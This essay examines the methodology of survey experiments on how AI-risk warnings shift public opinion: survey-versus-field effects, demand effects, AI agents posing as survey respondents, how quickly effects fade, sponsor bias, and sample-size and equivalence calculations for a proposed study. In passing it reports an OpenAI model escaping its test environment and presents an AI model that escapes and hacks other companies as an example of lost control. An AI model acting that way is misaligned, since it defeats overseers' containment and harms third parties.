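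Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large a video ad's real-world effect would be compared with its effect in a survey. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. If 14% were right for AI warnings, the 6.7-point rise in support for government intervention that Battiston and colleagues found would shrink to about one point. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives a much lower ratio for ads in non-presidential US races in 2020, where a 1.5-point effect in a survey corresponds to 0.015 points in the field.

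Voters may be unusually hard to persuade during election campaigns, since most have already picked a side. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* reports an average effect of zero both across 40 earlier field experiments and across nine new ones. Opinions about AI are probably less settled, so warnings may lose less of their effect outside the survey than campaign ads do.

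Most experiments also show people one message without a reply. In experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to rally, competition between messages changed their influence but did not eliminate it. In the AI Impacts survey, more people lowered their estimate of the danger than raised it after reading arguments shown with objections. A warning of extinction therefore probably seems more persuasive when tested alone than it would in a debate.

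### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may guess a study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. This is called a demand effect, and it would exaggerate the measured effect of a warning.

Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, seem to be small in online surveys. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results. Paying participants to confirm the hypothesis changed the results only some of the time. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 73% of participants guessed that the study was about creators' influence on political attitudes, but the researchers found no sign that this had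 driven the results. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

But a small bias can matter when the effects are also small. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tried to provoke demand effects in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, that is slightly more than a rise of 0.3 points. Ordinary surveys don't try to provoke this bias, so it is probably smaller in them.

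The reassuring evidence comes mainly from anonymous online surveys. It applies less well to the Harvard event, where Kestin and Soares stood in front of the people they were polling, or to readers answering questions from a blogger they liked.

### Opt-in panels

An opt-in panel can give a misleading estimate of how worried the public is and still give a good estimate of a message's effect, because the control group comes from the same panel. The effect estimate is wrong for the public only if panel members react to messages differently from other people.

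People who often take surveys might react less to a framing than other people would. Mummolo and Peterson cite research in which experienced participants showed smaller effects than newcomers. But Chen and colleagues found that panel members engaged more with the study's chatbot than people recruited through Meta did, which could make the panel's results too large. Careless respondents make measured effects smaller. If 10% of people click at random, a true effect of 0.10 will look like 0.09.

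A newer worry is that some respondents are AI agents. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one that answers surveys, and it evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. His test didn't measure how often AI agents answer real surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* describes a later study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The panel company Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine its detection tool.

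How much AI respondents distort the results depends on their share of the sample. Suppose a warning moves their answers by one standard deviation, because they give whatever answer seems to follow from the text. They would add a negligible 0.01 standard deviations to the measured effect if they made up 1% of the sample, but 0.16 if they made up 16%, which could be more than the effect on real people.

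### How quickly effects fade

Most experiments on AI risk measure people's views within minutes of the message, but studies on other subjects give some idea of how much of the effect would last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up chatbot conversations about British politics, and *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested messages about climate change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted people again up to ten months after a conversation.

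| What people saw | Time since | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| One message about climate change | 1 week | 32% |
| Three messages about climate change | 1 week | 83% |
| Chatbot favorable to social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Chatbot on British politics (*Levers*) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbot on immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chatbot on British policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 14% |

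Repeating the climate message made its effect last longer but didn't make it larger. After eight weeks this advantage was gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. The effect of reading five headlines may fade faster than the effect of a conversation, since reading them takes less effort. In the job-loss experiment by Battiston and colleagues, differences between the groups were no longer significant after about two months.

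Some effects do last. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) cites a study in which news stories about hog farms shifted support for regulation by 24 percentage points at first, and the effect was still 25 points three weeks later. Coppock hypothesizes that messages fade quickly if they only remind people of a familiar idea, and last longer if they teach people something. The effect of an extinction warning might therefore last among people who have never heard the argument but fade quickly among those who have.

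People also see many news stories, and years of coverage could affect fear of extinction or concern about present harms more than any experiment has measured. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Dynamic Persuasion*, based on experiments with partisan media, that an adequate test of this cumulative effect would need an unrealistic number of participants.

### Intentions and actions

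The petitions in the job-loss experiment showed that people overstate what they will do. People also overstate what they have done. *How social media creators shape mass politics* checked voting records and found that 28% of participants had falsely reported voting. The treatment effects were nearly the same for people who misreported and those who told the truth, so this kind of exaggeration does not necessarily distort a comparison between groups.

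More seriously, the message that changes minds best may not be the one that gets people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots tried to change attitudes or to get people to sign real petitions and donate money. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior were correlated. All eight strategies designed to produce action did so better than the strategy that changed attitudes most.

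A message that barely raises concern could therefore still bring in signatures. But effects on action can also fade. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Sponsors

Groups that want stronger action on AI, such as the AI Policy Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, carried out or published many of these studies. The 19-point swing on data centers shows how much a sponsor could tilt a poll by choosing the wording, and opponents of regulation could do the same in the other direction.

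A sponsor can also publish the tests that worked and keep quiet about the others. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is in research on AI messages, but its possible size is easy to work out. Suppose a message truly raises concern by 0.05 standard deviations, and several groups test it with 500 people in the control group and 500 in the message group. To be significant, a result must be at least this large:

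1.96 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

If only statistically significant increases are published, every published estimate will be more than twice the true effect. Preregistration helps readers notice missing results if they look up what the researchers registered.

### What people have already heard

Experiments understate how much the argument for extinction risk has influenced people, because the argument had already persuaded some people in the control group before the survey began. Their concern counts as part of the baseline.

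Suppose a warning raises concern by 0.3 standard deviations the first time someone hears it and has no effect after that. If a third of the participants have heard it before, the experiment will find an average effect of only 0.2. The Harvard results fit this pattern, since people new to the subject changed their views the most. The smaller effect is the right one for a campaigner deciding whether to repeat the argument, but it doesn't measure how much the argument has already changed public opinion since 2023.

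### Why older results may not describe late 2026

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in the first half of 2024, and Trippenbach and colleagues ran theirs in October 2025. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could point to AI systems capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad and contributing to theoretical physics. The OpenAI model escaped its test environment after that, and AI leaders issued their warnings in September.

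Events like these can change how worried people are to begin with, how much a warning adds, or both. These invented averages on a ten-point scale show the difference:

| | Control group | Read a warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| 2026, if only the baseline rose | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| 2026, if only the effect shrank | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| 2026, if both happened | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 |

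A new poll can show that baseline opinion has moved, as the polls of September 2026 may have done, but only repeating the experiment with the same texts and questions can show whether the framing's effect has changed. The effect could have grown, because a real escape makes warnings about loss of control easier to believe. It could also have shrunk, because more people now know the argument and people who are already worried have less room to become more worried.

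People may also have come to interpret the questions differently. For *What Do People Really Think About AI*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then interviewed them about what they had been picturing. Agreement was 62% among those thinking only of their own use of AI and 31% among the 36% who also considered its effects on society. If news coverage raised that 36% to 60% and agreement within each group stayed the same, overall agreement would fall from about 51% to 43%. The two groups may differ in other ways, because Second Raven didn't randomly assign what people thought about.

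The line between present harms and existential risk has become less clear. A model that escapes and hacks other companies causes present harm and is also an example of lost control. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi found a separation between answers about the two kinds of risk, but it may no longer hold.

### What else changes along with "extinction"

A headline about extinction usually differs from one about job loss in timing, source and vividness as well as in outcome. Methodologists call this a bundled treatment. If the extinction headline worries readers more, the word "extinction" may account for little of the added worry. Hoes and Gilardi removed one such difference by using the same writing style for all their headlines.

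The amount of information in a text can also affect the results. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims each kind of persuader made in a conversation, and found that the average number explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Limiting the AI to human speed and message length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made it 4.2 points less persuasive. A text about biased software with five statistics might therefore be more persuasive than a text about extinction with one, regardless of which risk people find more alarming.

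Although survey texts that combine a risk with other features can show an editor how ordinary stories about extinction affect readers, because those stories combine them too, they are less useful to a speechwriter deciding whether to replace "everyone will die" with "we will lose control for good", who needs to know the effect of that change alone.

### A study that would isolate the outcome

To answer the speechwriter's question, researchers could write a short text about AI systems that take over governments and armies, and give it two endings. In one, everyone dies, and in the other, everyone survives but never regains a say in how the world is run. A third text would describe a present harm, with the same source, length and number of factual claims. A control group would read an equally long text about a neutral use of AI, such as weather forecasting.

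The present-harm text can't fully match the others, because they describe future harms. Researchers could partly deal with this by comparing a text about job losses today with one about job losses 20 years from now.

Each framing would need perhaps ten versions, varying the route to AI takeover or the present harms described. Every takeover story would appear with both an extinction ending and a disempowerment ending, so that a gripping story strengthens both framings equally.

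Everyone would then rate, in random order, how likely, serious and worrying they find each risk, including the ones they hadn't read about. They would also rank the risks. A second survey five weeks later would repeat the questions.

To measure costly behavior, a study could let participants divide a bonus of a few dollars between themselves, a charity working on catastrophic risk and one working on present harms. This would test the distraction hypothesis directly, because a dollar given to one charity can't go to the other.

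*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a registered plan for an experiment on AI and jobs, already has some of these features. The control group watches a video about an economic theorem, and one outcome is whether people opt in to learning new skills. The plan calls for 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group.

#### How many people it would need

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. If *d* is the difference in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

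n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called power. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to about 6,300. With 250 people per group, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more.

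| What the study should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.1 | 1,570 |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons | 2,100 |
| A rise in petition signing from 3% to 4% | 5,300 |
| A difference of 0.05 | 6,300 |
| A difference of 0.1 that halves by the follow-up, if two thirds of people return | 9,400 |

The two takeover texts would probably differ less from each other than from the control, so a more realistic target for comparing extinction with survival without power is 6,300 people per group, or 25,200 across four groups. Researchers could cut this roughly in half by also asking about concern beforehand, if the earlier answers correlate at about 0.7 with the later ones. Asking a week ahead would make it harder for participants to connect the two surveys.

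#### How to show that concern did not fall

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction leaves concern about present harms intact by using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every change large enough to matter. An ordinary significance test can't establish that concern is intact. The standard equivalence test looks for changes in both directions, but the distraction hypothesis predicts only a fall in concern, so a one-sided version, called a noninferiority test, is enough.

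Suppose the smallest fall that matters is 0.1 standard deviations, and each group has 1,570 people. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate:

| Estimated change in concern about present harms | 95% interval | Significant fall? | Rules out a fall of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 | No | Yes |
| −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.02 | No | No |
| −0.08 | −0.15 to −0.01 | Yes | No |

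Only the first result supports a claim of "no crowding out". The second is inconclusive, although a careless reader would take both to mean "no effect". If the true change is zero, a study with 1,570 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.1. To have the same chance of ruling out a fall of 0.05, it needs 6,300 per group.

The choice of 0.1 or 0.05 is a judgment about how large an effect matters, and researchers should preregister it so they can't pick a convenient figure afterwards. They could sensibly base it on the message's intended effect. If a text raises concern about extinction by 0.1 standard deviations, a fall of 0.1 in concern about present harms would cancel the gain, so a study that rules out only larger falls could not rule out the critics' main worry.
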